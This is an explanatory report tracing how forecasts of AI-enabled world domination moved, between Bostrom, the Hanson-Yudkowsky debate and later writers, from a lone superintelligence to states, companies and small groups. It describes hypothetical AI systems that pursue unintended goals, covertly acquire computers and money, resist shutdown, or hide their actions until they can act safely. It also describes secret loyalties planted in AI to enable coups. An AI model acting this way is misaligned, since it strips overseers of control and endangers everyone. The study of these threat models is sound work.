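# How forecasts of AI dominance moved from AI systems to states and small groups after 2020

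## What does it mean for one actor to dominate the world through AI?

Since the 1990s, writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether it could give a single actor lasting control of the world. That actor might be an AI system pursuing its own goals, a company, a state such as the United States or China, or a small group of people whose AI systems obey them. Most of these writers expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do roughly all the cognitive work that humans can do, and then superintelligence, which goes well beyond it. They disagree about how quickly this would happen and who would be in charge afterwards.

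For years, discussion of AI dominance centered on one scenario, in which a single project builds a single AI that improves itself until it can overpower everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported that he had often heard people describe this "original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that they thought it very unrealistic. Many forecasts since then, especially since 2024, have a leading state or a small group of people gaining dominance instead of an AI. Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for both kinds of forecast, and he never limited it to AI systems.

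### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005, printed in a journal in 2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

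A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart would each meet this definition of a singleton. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it. Bostrom (1998) had already written in an online message that a singleton could contain many independent human minds. All these examples could solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

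"Singleton" is therefore a broader term than "domination", since a world republic could form without anyone overpowering anyone else. The forecasts in this report concern the narrower case in which one part of today's world gains control over the rest. Bostrom's note covers that case too. He listed several dangers that a well-made singleton could avert, including a state, elite group or individual gaining a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and using it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He added that the winner might then form a singleton. So the idea included humans using AI to dominate others by 2005, long before the recent forecasts.

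The stakes are high largely because one actor's dominance could be permanent. When an ordinary state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies remain as examples for reformers. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it lacks these checks, and Bostrom thought it might last indefinitely if its surveillance were good enough.

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom introduced this definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes it. Bostrom asks whether a machine intelligence "project", which can be a government programme, a firm or a few programmers, could gain such an advantage. The definition on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site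 of the effective altruism movement, applies to any "agent" and makes the advantage relative to the agent's situation, so a technology that would have let an agent conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

An actor could gain a decisive advantage without using it to dominate the world. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, asked separately whether a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it would then form a singleton. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for four years from 1945, yet it did not take over the world. Readers in the group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a quick attack on Soviet cities might have worked, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace thought American domination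 plausible, but noted that any small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to dominate the world with the bomb. Forecasters now disagree about whether AI would divide knowledge from force as the bomb did, when physicists had the knowledge but the state had the bombers, and this is one of their main disagreements.

Bostrom did think that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to take the second step and use a decisive advantage. Human conspirators have to worry that a smaller clique among them will overthrow the rest, and people and governments are often unwilling to gamble on total power. A unified machine might have neither problem. This argument leaves open who would get a decisive advantage in the first place.

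### Takeoff, explosion and polarity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers often use "slow" for a change that takes only a few years, so two people who predict a slow takeoff may have very different lengths of time in mind. Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that the frontrunner finishes before anyone else has properly begun.

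An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that feeds on itself: AI does the research that improves AI, and the better AI then does the research faster. Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply most of the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes a "crossover" after which the AI itself supplies much of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

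The outcome depends on how recalcitrance, the denominator, changes as intelligence grows. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If recalcitrance rises faster than effort, progress slows and there is no explosion. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to predict which case will occur. The person who wrote the reading group's summary called Bostrom's case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book and did not think it held up.

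The terms for these outcomes come from international relations. According to the EA Forum entry on polarity (2021), scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two or more than two centres of power, though some writers use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar. The looser usage fits questions about domination by one actor. It makes a lasting standoff between an American and a Chinese superintelligence multipolar, because each side keeps independent power.

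Two further terms classify unipolar outcomes by how they come about. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against the wishes of the humans who built or run them. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to gain control of a state or the world. Some unipolar outcomes fit neither term. If humanity deliberately handed government to an AI it trusted, the result would be an AI singleton without an AI takeover. A state that outgrew its rivals under its ordinary constitution would dominate without a human takeover.

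### Four possible holders

Who ends up with the power depends heavily on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that some human intends, whoever that human is.

| Holder of dominance | Who gives the orders | What must be true of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | The system itself, even if people still hold the formal offices | It failed, and the system has goals nobody intended; or it worked, and people chose to hand over control |
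| A company | Its executives and board | The systems reliably follow the company, even when a government objects |
| A state | The government, through its regular chain of command | The systems reliably follow lawful authority, and no private loyalty overrides it |
| A small group inside a company or state | A few people acting outside the institution's rules | The systems follow these people even against the institution and the law |

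Recent writing considers dominance by countries, trading blocs, companies and small groups. "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and warns that authoritarian states could use it for world conquest. Forethought asks whether a country, a trading bloc or a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. It also considers a small group that seizes a country in a coup and then has obedient AI systems automate the country's government and economy. A coup is AI-enabled when AI replaces the human cooperation it would otherwise need. One way to prepare such a coup would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone deliberately builds into an AI system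 so that it serves a particular person or group.

An involuntary loss of control to AI requires alignment to fail, whereas domination by a company, a state or a clique requires it to work well enough for the systems to carry out orders. Someone who grows more confident about technical alignment should therefore, other things being equal, shift some probability from AI takeover to human domination, even if their views on politics and human nature haven't changed.

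### One lead in different hands

Suppose a California laboratory's AI systems begin to do most of its research in January, and its closest rivals, one American and one Chinese, reach the same point in July. Suppose also that six months is long enough to produce a decisive strategic advantage, though many people doubt this.

Suppose the systems have picked up goals in training that the laboratory's tests do not detect. By March they are producing research faster than the staff can check it, and the staff, who want to keep their lead, approve most of it unread. The systems use their access to obtain computers and money beyond the laboratory's reach. In June the managers try to shut them down and cannot. This is an AI takeover. Kokotajlo suggested, in a later comment under Grace's summary, that a takeover could resemble a world war between human factions in which an AI advises one side and somehow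 ends up in charge.

In another scenario, the AI systems do exactly what the laboratory tells them, and the company that runs it gains the advantage. Its board keeps the best model for the company's own use, buys computing power and invests the profits in automated factories. Its lawyers hold off the competition authorities, and ministries come to depend on its services. By the time rivals catch up in software, the company owns more industry than they can match. All this can happen only if the government allows it. Forethought considers this outcome unlikely but plausible, and notes that a government would have very strong security reasons to step in.

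If the government steps in, say in February, the same engineers may keep working on the same code but take orders from Washington. Officials would then use the AI for weapons, intelligence and industrial planning. By July the United States would have the lead, and how it used that lead would depend on elected leaders, courts and generals.

With one change to that story, a small group dominates instead of the state. Before the transfer, the chief executive and three engineers train the systems to put the wishes of those four people above every other instruction, and to hide this priority. The government then installs the systems in its ministries and armed forces. The state appears to have won the race, but in an emergency the systems take orders from the four people. A president and a few aides could gain the same control from within the government by having the systems answer to them personally.

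The technical lead is the same in each case, but the outcomes differ in whether the AI systems obey, whom they obey, and whether an outside institution can take control of the laboratory. Power could also pass from one holder to the next. For example, the state might take over the laboratory in February, a clique might take over the state in May, and in June the clique might find that its AI systems had never been loyal. A forecast that "the United States will dominate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a date and who controls the United States.

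The lead might also leave no single actor dominant. The laboratory could sell its models to customers everywhere, as most inventors do. Its AI might then outperform the rest of humanity combined but still lack a decisive strategic advantage, as Grace observed, because copies working for different owners do not form one strategic unit.

### Three meanings of a shift in forecasts

The claim that forecasts have moved from AI systems to states and small groups could mean that individual forecasters have changed their probabilities. For example, a researcher might have given 30% to AI takeover and 5% to human takeover in 2018, and now give 15% and 20%. Showing such a change requires dated estimates from the same person for events defined in the same way. A higher figure for human takeover would not be enough by itself, because the researcher might have raised both numbers after coming to expect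 powerful AI sooner.

Or the same people may have changed their subject but not their forecasts. Suppose the researcher still gives 30% and 5%, but writes her next five papers on coups because she has decided that hundreds of colleagues are working on misaligned AI and almost nobody is working on coups. A reader who counts papers could mistake this for a change in her forecast. Her stated reasons for choosing the topic are better evidence of what she expects than the topic itself.

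New people may also have joined the discussion. Specialists in defence, economics or constitutional law tend to write about states, firms and officeholders because these are what they know. If a hundred of them start publishing on AI, the average forecast can change a lot even if no earlier writer changes their mind. Only comparing forecasts writer by writer can show whether people changed their minds or new people joined.

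The focus of forecasts can shift because forecasters revise their probabilities, because researchers change subject, or because new people join the field. These can happen together, but they aren't equally strong evidence about what will happen. When well-informed people revise their probabilities in response to new evidence, others have some reason to revise theirs. A change of subject mostly shows where researchers think more work would be useful. Newcomers may know things the earlier writers didn't, or may not have considered the earlier arguments, and we can't tell which from the number of newcomers alone.

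## What did forecasters expect before 2020?

Much of the early argument about AI dominance took place between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog. They spent much of late 2008 debating whether an AI could "foom", or improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Bostrom took up many of the same questions in *Superintelligence* (2014), and members of Katja Grace's online reading group then critiqued his argument in detail.

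### Could one project outgrow everyone else?

Hanson opened on 12 November 2008 by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It emerges only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

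The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled to the future and seen modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He questioned why a small team of AI minds would do any better.

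Yudkowsky thought that whether a competitor takes over depends largely on what he called recursivity, or how quickly it can use what it produces to improve itself further. Human brains had enough recursivity to take over from other animals, but Engelbart's laboratory had too little to take over from its competitors. An AI that redesigns itself could have far more than either. He also saw no reason to think human minds are near the limit of what is possible, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and evolution put the brain together haphazardly.

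He also did not think that the rest of the world could make up for a better mind with greater numbers. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees together cannot match one human. Ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do the work of a hundred researchers over a century, although the person-years are the same. A well-designed mind would also need less data, so it could get all the outside knowledge it needed from a few programmers and, later, from material online. Its growth would then depend very little on trade.

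Hanson's main objection concerned whether a mind's power comes mostly from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, or from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill inside it. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating content, developers can share and trade it, and common standards make this easier. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others. In 2011 he compared a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, with the subways in the right places, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the people already in it and the many specific things they do.

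Hanson also calculated that if a project found twenty deep architectural insights and each doubled its effectiveness, the total gain would be 2²⁰, or about a millionfold. He thought this was nowhere near enough to turn an insignificant machine into one that could take over the world, so there would have to be many more such insights, or much stronger ones, all within reach of one team. He had mostly seen permutations of a few recycled architectures in the AI research he had read.

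Both men looked to history for support. Hanson said that the first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, whereas farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. He said Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He thought the first movers' advantage had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected leaks to limit the next leader too.

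Yudkowsky thought the next transition would look more like the one that put humans ahead of chimpanzees. He argued that a small change in brain architecture must have been enough, because the two species have almost the same brain areas and their lines split only about five million years ago. He also noted that chimpanzees have no specialized knowledge that lets them outdo humans in any branch of science. Hanson answered that chimpanzees may lack social skills more than intelligence, and that humans became powerful by accumulating culture. If someone gave a group of humans slightly better brains and left them isolated in a forest, he said, modern civilization would still outcompete them. Neither could settle the point, and Yudkowsky admitted that nearly all of this was reasoning from a single sample, since the human takeover happened only once.

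### How fast, and with what probability?

Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, far more than the vast majority of AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He expected that it would take some years to bring an AI to a critical point, and that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology and grow further after that.

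Yudkowsky based the one-week figure on a count of computing steps. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, so he thought a self-improving AI would probably need either less than a week or more than a century. The argument holds only if every power of ten is about equally likely, which he had not shown, and he called it a naive version of the argument. He said his conclusion would hold equally well for a two-year takeoff, provided it stayed inside one project. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented.

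On 18 November 2008 Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10%, but that figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view and only a lower bound, not Yudkowsky's own forecast. Neither estimate covers slower takeovers, takeovers by several AI systems, or emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before hand-coded AI and guessed that they would take roughly two to six decades.

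Despite their different numbers, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. Hanson expected the world economy's growth rate to jump by a factor of a hundred or a thousand at some point in that century. In 2011 he told the audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on it.

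Yudkowsky also made an argument that did not depend on a lone AI. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AI systems will keep pace with one another than that humans will keep pace with them. If evenly matched AI systems had no regard for humans, they could agree to exclude them from the legal system. Hanson replied that the AI systems would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans while preserving those institutions would be far from easy. So by 2008 there was already a forecast in which AI systems control a multipolar world.

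### Bostrom's frontrunner argument

Bostrom's version of the argument depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next. According to Grace's summary, leaders in the historical examples he considered were ahead by a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts decades, a rival six months behind goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader, but if it lasts a week, the leader finishes before that rival begins. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the result depends on whether the lead grows during takeoff.

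A short lead in time can become a large lead in capability if progress is fast enough. If two projects follow the same path, one a time *L* behind the other, and capability doubles every *D*, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. A three-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes six months, and about 8,000 times as capable if doubling takes a week.

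If growth accelerates, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's rises as well. If ability *I* grows according to d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If this held forever, ability would become infinite at some date *T*, and at time *t* a leader with a lead of *L* would be (*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*) times as capable as the follower. A project with a one-month lead would be 8% ahead a year before *T*, twice as capable a month before, and 31 times as capable the day before. Real growth would eventually reach limits, and the follower could then catch up unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that.

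Bostrom listed other factors that affect the gap between the leading project and its rivals. Ideas may spread, governments may regulate the leader or take its winnings, and a project may find it easier to stay ahead once it has a large enough lead. AI might also solve the problem of keeping people loyal. Grace noted that early in takeoff, before the AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly.

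Copying the leader would shrink *L* directly. A group member writing as Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Governments with good monitoring could also afford a team to reverse-engineer whatever they found. Daniel Filan later replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might depend on the leader's particular hardware.

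A lead brings dominance only if its holder acts on it, and Bostrom expected people to be more reluctant than an AI to gamble on total power. Larks applied this to the American nuclear monopoly, arguing that the United States would probably have refused an even chance of global hegemony or destruction, while an AI might accept the bet if it had no risk aversion or moral rules and wanted the resources of the whole reachable universe. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under a United Nations body. Another member, SteveG, recalled that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because communist countries were outvoted there.

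The nuclear case supports Bostrom's claim about human restraint, though it's only one case, and the Americans' advantage may have been too small to be decisive. It gives no evidence that an AI would be bolder, since that depends on the AI's goals.

### Objections from the reading group

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave the most developed reply in a guest section of Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. A small group with better technology that does research more slowly than everyone else combined will eventually fall behind. It will also usually want to sell the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage from AI therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

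Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A 10,000-fold rise is a little over thirteen doublings, so by the calculation above, a team with a three-month lead would need its abilities to double about every week.

A member called diegocaleiro thought this threshold was too high. He argued that a project didn't need half of the world economy if it controlled the right part, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that a project that stole faster than the economy grew could capture most of what others produced. Christiano replied in the comments that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.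 He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that a government was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's.

One route Christiano did allow for was an abrupt change in the value of different resources, which could take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. AI research capacity, for example, might go from a small part of the economy to most of it. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely too, and less likely if people saw it coming. He and Bostrom disagreed about whether very fast changes in capability would happen, but they agreed that such changes would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

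Forecasters repeatedly discussed whether a leader in AI would sell its advances or hoard them. Grace doubted that this would be much of a strategic decision, because one option would probably be obviously better when the time came. She gave the example of the inventor of writing, who should probably not have kept it secret to seize power. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that draws on Bostrom's book, adds that even a project that keeps its algorithms secret may find it most profitable to rent out its AI as a service. Rivals with money could then use the best available intelligence to build their own. The exception would be if investment in intelligence kept earning more than any other investment and the returns kept rising, because the leader could then put all its output into improving itself.

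Other members doubted that a project could stay secret long enough to gain dominance. TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined a hedge fund with a hidden AI that becomes superhuman at trading and cyberattacks. He expected competitors to notice the fund's profits and investigators to follow before the AI had learned to influence politicians or build robot guards. He thought that learning to lead people takes decades, citing 155 heads of government who had first taken office at an average age of 54. Those figures describe human careers, however, and Lumifer objected that what typically happens doesn't show what is possible.

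SteveG doubted that any AI could keep every other AI from surviving in some niche or fleeing into space. Sebastian Hagen replied that a dominant AI wouldn't have to, since it could watch the others and step in only when one became too powerful. He thought a single AI would very probably gain a decisive advantage eventually, if not during the first takeoff then in the billions of years that followed. This forecast is much weaker than Yudkowsky's because it allows for a long multipolar period in which people could still affect the outcome.

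### Human rulers in the early writing

Early writers also discussed human rulers, although they usually gave them a smaller role than machines. Bostrom wrote in 2005 about states, elite groups and individuals that might misuse superintelligence, and Hanson's first post in the 2008 debate was about a firm that plans to take over the world.

Hanson suspected Yudkowsky of wanting to take over the world himself. Yudkowsky hoped that careful researchers would build a "Friendly" AI with good and stable values. Hanson warned that most people who thought such a plan could succeed would see it as an act of war, however kind the AI's values were supposed to be. He added that the AI's creators would probably tell it to love them, their descendants and their associates.

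Yudkowsky objected that this was unfair and inaccurate. He wanted programmers to have an AI work out what the whole human species would want after reflection and act on the values with the most coherent support, rather than give it their own favourite ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism. Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice and that many people would not be grateful for it. Four days later Yudkowsky asked how someone with unlimited power could avoid taking over the world, given that doing nothing would leave the sick and the poor as they were.

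Successful human tyrants play little part in Yudkowsky's forecast, because he expected the AI's builders to fail. In his default case, researchers with shallow insight make an AI whose values drift as it improves itself, until it is clever enough to fix them permanently. He thought that English sentences such as "make people happy" could not specify an AI's values and that testing could not guarantee them. On this view, a would-be dictator would face the same technical problem as a well-meaning laboratory and would lose control in the same way. Anyone who thought alignment was this hard therefore had little reason to write about human takeover, even if they thought very badly of human rulers.

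Bostrom gave states more attention. He distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and he thought governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor or take over the leading projects. They might also miss it, because a small project that is secret from the start is hard to trace, and because firms and academics might campaign against the idea that their research is dangerous. Sebastian Hagen wrote in Grace's reading group that he hadn't properly considered states monopolizing AI until he read Bostrom's chapter. Larks thought a government would find it easier to nationalize the best projects than to ban all of them, and feared that this would encourage an arms race. TRIZ-Ingenieur thought the greatest danger was that a well-funded intelligence agency would be the first to achieve an intelligence explosion.

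Hanson's case against a lone leader also had a gap concerning states. In a comment on his post *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a reader pointed out that his arguments about small teams do not apply to countries, which begin with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. The reader reported that Hanson had a separate reply, that governments would be too stupid to recognize the technology early enough. Another reader doubted that this was true of agencies whose job is to watch for such things. The first reader then noted that four years separated the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, and that four years could be a very long time once AI reached human level. This reasoning, from soon after the 2011 debate, is close to that behind later forecasts of dominance by a leading state.

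### Who expected an AI singleton?

In 2008, Yudkowsky credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good and said that numerous other AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson's impression was that most of the world, including most AI researchers, disagreed with Yudkowsky. He argued that if they had agreed, governments would probably already be regulating AI development as severely as nuclear weapons. Neither had a survey to cite, but the lack of such regulation is some reason to doubt that policymakers shared Yudkowsky's fear.

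The audience at the 2011 live debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street, voted on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did. By Hanson's count, Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. The total fell by 20, and a reader who had heard the recording said that more people had become undecided. The audience was small and unrepresentative, and the motion would also be true if the first mover were a company or a country whose AI obeyed it. Still, those who voted were about evenly split on a claim much weaker than Yudkowsky's forecast.

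Economists who followed the argument tended to side with Hanson. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in a decentralized way, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. Grace wrote in 2014 that few people believed a single AI project would dictate the future, often because they did not expect one project to become more capable than the world within a month. Hanson was still unconvinced in September 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later.

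The AI singleton was probably never the majority expectation among AI researchers or economists. It was the leading scenario for Yudkowsky and an important one for Bostrom and the people who read them, but even some members of Grace's group rejected it. It got so much attention partly because people who thought it unlikely, such as Hanson and Christiano, still considered it worth examining. If forecasts have shifted since then, what most specialists believe has probably changed less than what they write about.

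## What made a lone AI system pulling ahead seem less likely?

Paul Christiano had argued in Grace's reading group that one AI project was unlikely to outgrow the world. In February 2018 he published a broader essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, in which he argued that AI would transform the economy in stages before anyone built a superintelligence. A later essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, treats Christiano as Hanson's successor. Hanson's version of the argument had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced much faster than the brain emulations he expected.

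### Would a slightly worse AI come first?

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the 3% he took as normal, so even his slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period of 30% growth in between, and whoever built AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage.

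He thought the slow version was more likely because somebody would probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would bring almost as much growth and military power. The owner of the best system would then face rivals with systems nearly as good. Investors would help close any gap. If a project could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less capable AI that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits.

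Christiano also responded to Yudkowsky's example of chimpanzees and humans. He argued that a small change could suddenly add a lot of the kind of usefulness that builds civilizations because evolution had not selected chimpanzees for it. AI developers want usefulness from the start, so they should find such improvements early and make smoother progress.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a September 2021 discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that some precursor would contain most of the technology but denied that it would have most of the effect. He said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought AI that improves AI could have a threshold like that of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average but keeps growing if it causes 1.001.

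He also expected AI behaviour to change at thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, and to act once it was certain it could hide everything. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption hold back the economy more than a lack of technology does. He said that designing a vaccine already took only a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay.

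If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, economic output is a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become, even if its abilities improve smoothly. He and Christiano disagree more deeply about whether nearly equal technology gives nearly equal power. AI models have improved in many small steps since 2021, which fits Christiano's account better, but a threshold could still lie ahead.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described a gradual takeoff. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. He based these estimates on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. On this schedule, a project one year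 behind could reach human-level AI just as the leader reached superhuman AI, so one project could still be far ahead even if progress were continuous.

### Losing control to many systems

Christiano expected AI to advance gradually, but he still wasn't confident that humans would stay in charge. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that AI catastrophe would probably not come from one malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He expected people to deploy AI widely first, and described two ways they could then lose control.

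In the first scenario, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, but helps less with those that are hard to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors try to influence the world with their profits, but advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People fix the worst problems for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for humans to reason about. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because most people really are getting richer, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

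The second way involves AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Training could produce them by accident, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, whatever a system wants to do with it later. These systems would be helpful until humanity could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. A war or a serious cyberattack might set it off. It might also happen without a visible disaster. Military leaders could give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

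Neither story requires any one AI to have a decisive advantage. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who have taken over the world's work. Humans could not easily reverse this, because the AI systems doing almost all the work would not want them to and could together stop them.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, commented that Christiano's essay misled readers into thinking that force would play no part. If AI systems ran every effective army, he said, humans could not win a conflict with them even if they united. A different commenter suggested that some countries might let AI-managed companies merge to gain an economic advantage, until a single AI ran a whole economy and eventually overpowered everyone else. Christiano accepted that this could make his scenario worse. He also wrote that if takeoff were fast enough,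 his expectations would be closer to the old picture, with much the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that humanity could die out without any one AI or company being the main cause. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" that begins with software for managing companies. Firms that use it outcompete firms that don't, so managers and then engineers lose their jobs to it. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, and too quickly for banks and regulators to follow. They supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use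 up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch also told the story with events in a different order, for example with companies automating engineers before managers, and each version ended the same way. Competitive pressure drives every version, so if one company were corrected, another would take its place. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off.

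Critch's story is partly about failed alignment, spread over many systems. A company's owners also need air and water, so an AI that really served them would not destroy either, but the AI systems in his story pursue whatever their early training rewarded. He recommended both giving each system better goals and reducing the pressure to compete. By 2021, AI risk researchers took these accounts seriously alongside that of a lone superintelligence, and respondents to a survey that year divided their probability among several such scenarios.

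### Large companies and scarce chips

Rising training costs changed who could plausibly hold a lead. In 2008, Yudkowsky had imagined a few programmers taking the lead, but in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training the GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million. A small team could still have an important idea, but it would need a rich company's money and computers to test it at the scale of the most advanced models.

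AI developers need advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of these chips to China. A government that can deny chips to a rival can influence a race between AI developers without writing AI software itself. It can also find a developer that needs a huge data centre much more easily than it could find the hidden projects that Bostrom's readers worried about.

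However, high costs don't keep followers out for long. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much computation was used to train some models. It also combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that sets OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released by a Chinese company in April 2026, scores almost 150 with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training computation. The computation estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two models' scores overlap, but a follower evidently doesn't have to use as much computation as the leader did.

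### How long must a lead last?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one actor could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead had plausibly been enough to take over the world. If the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are already fairly common, so a leader would only have to keep one for a few years.

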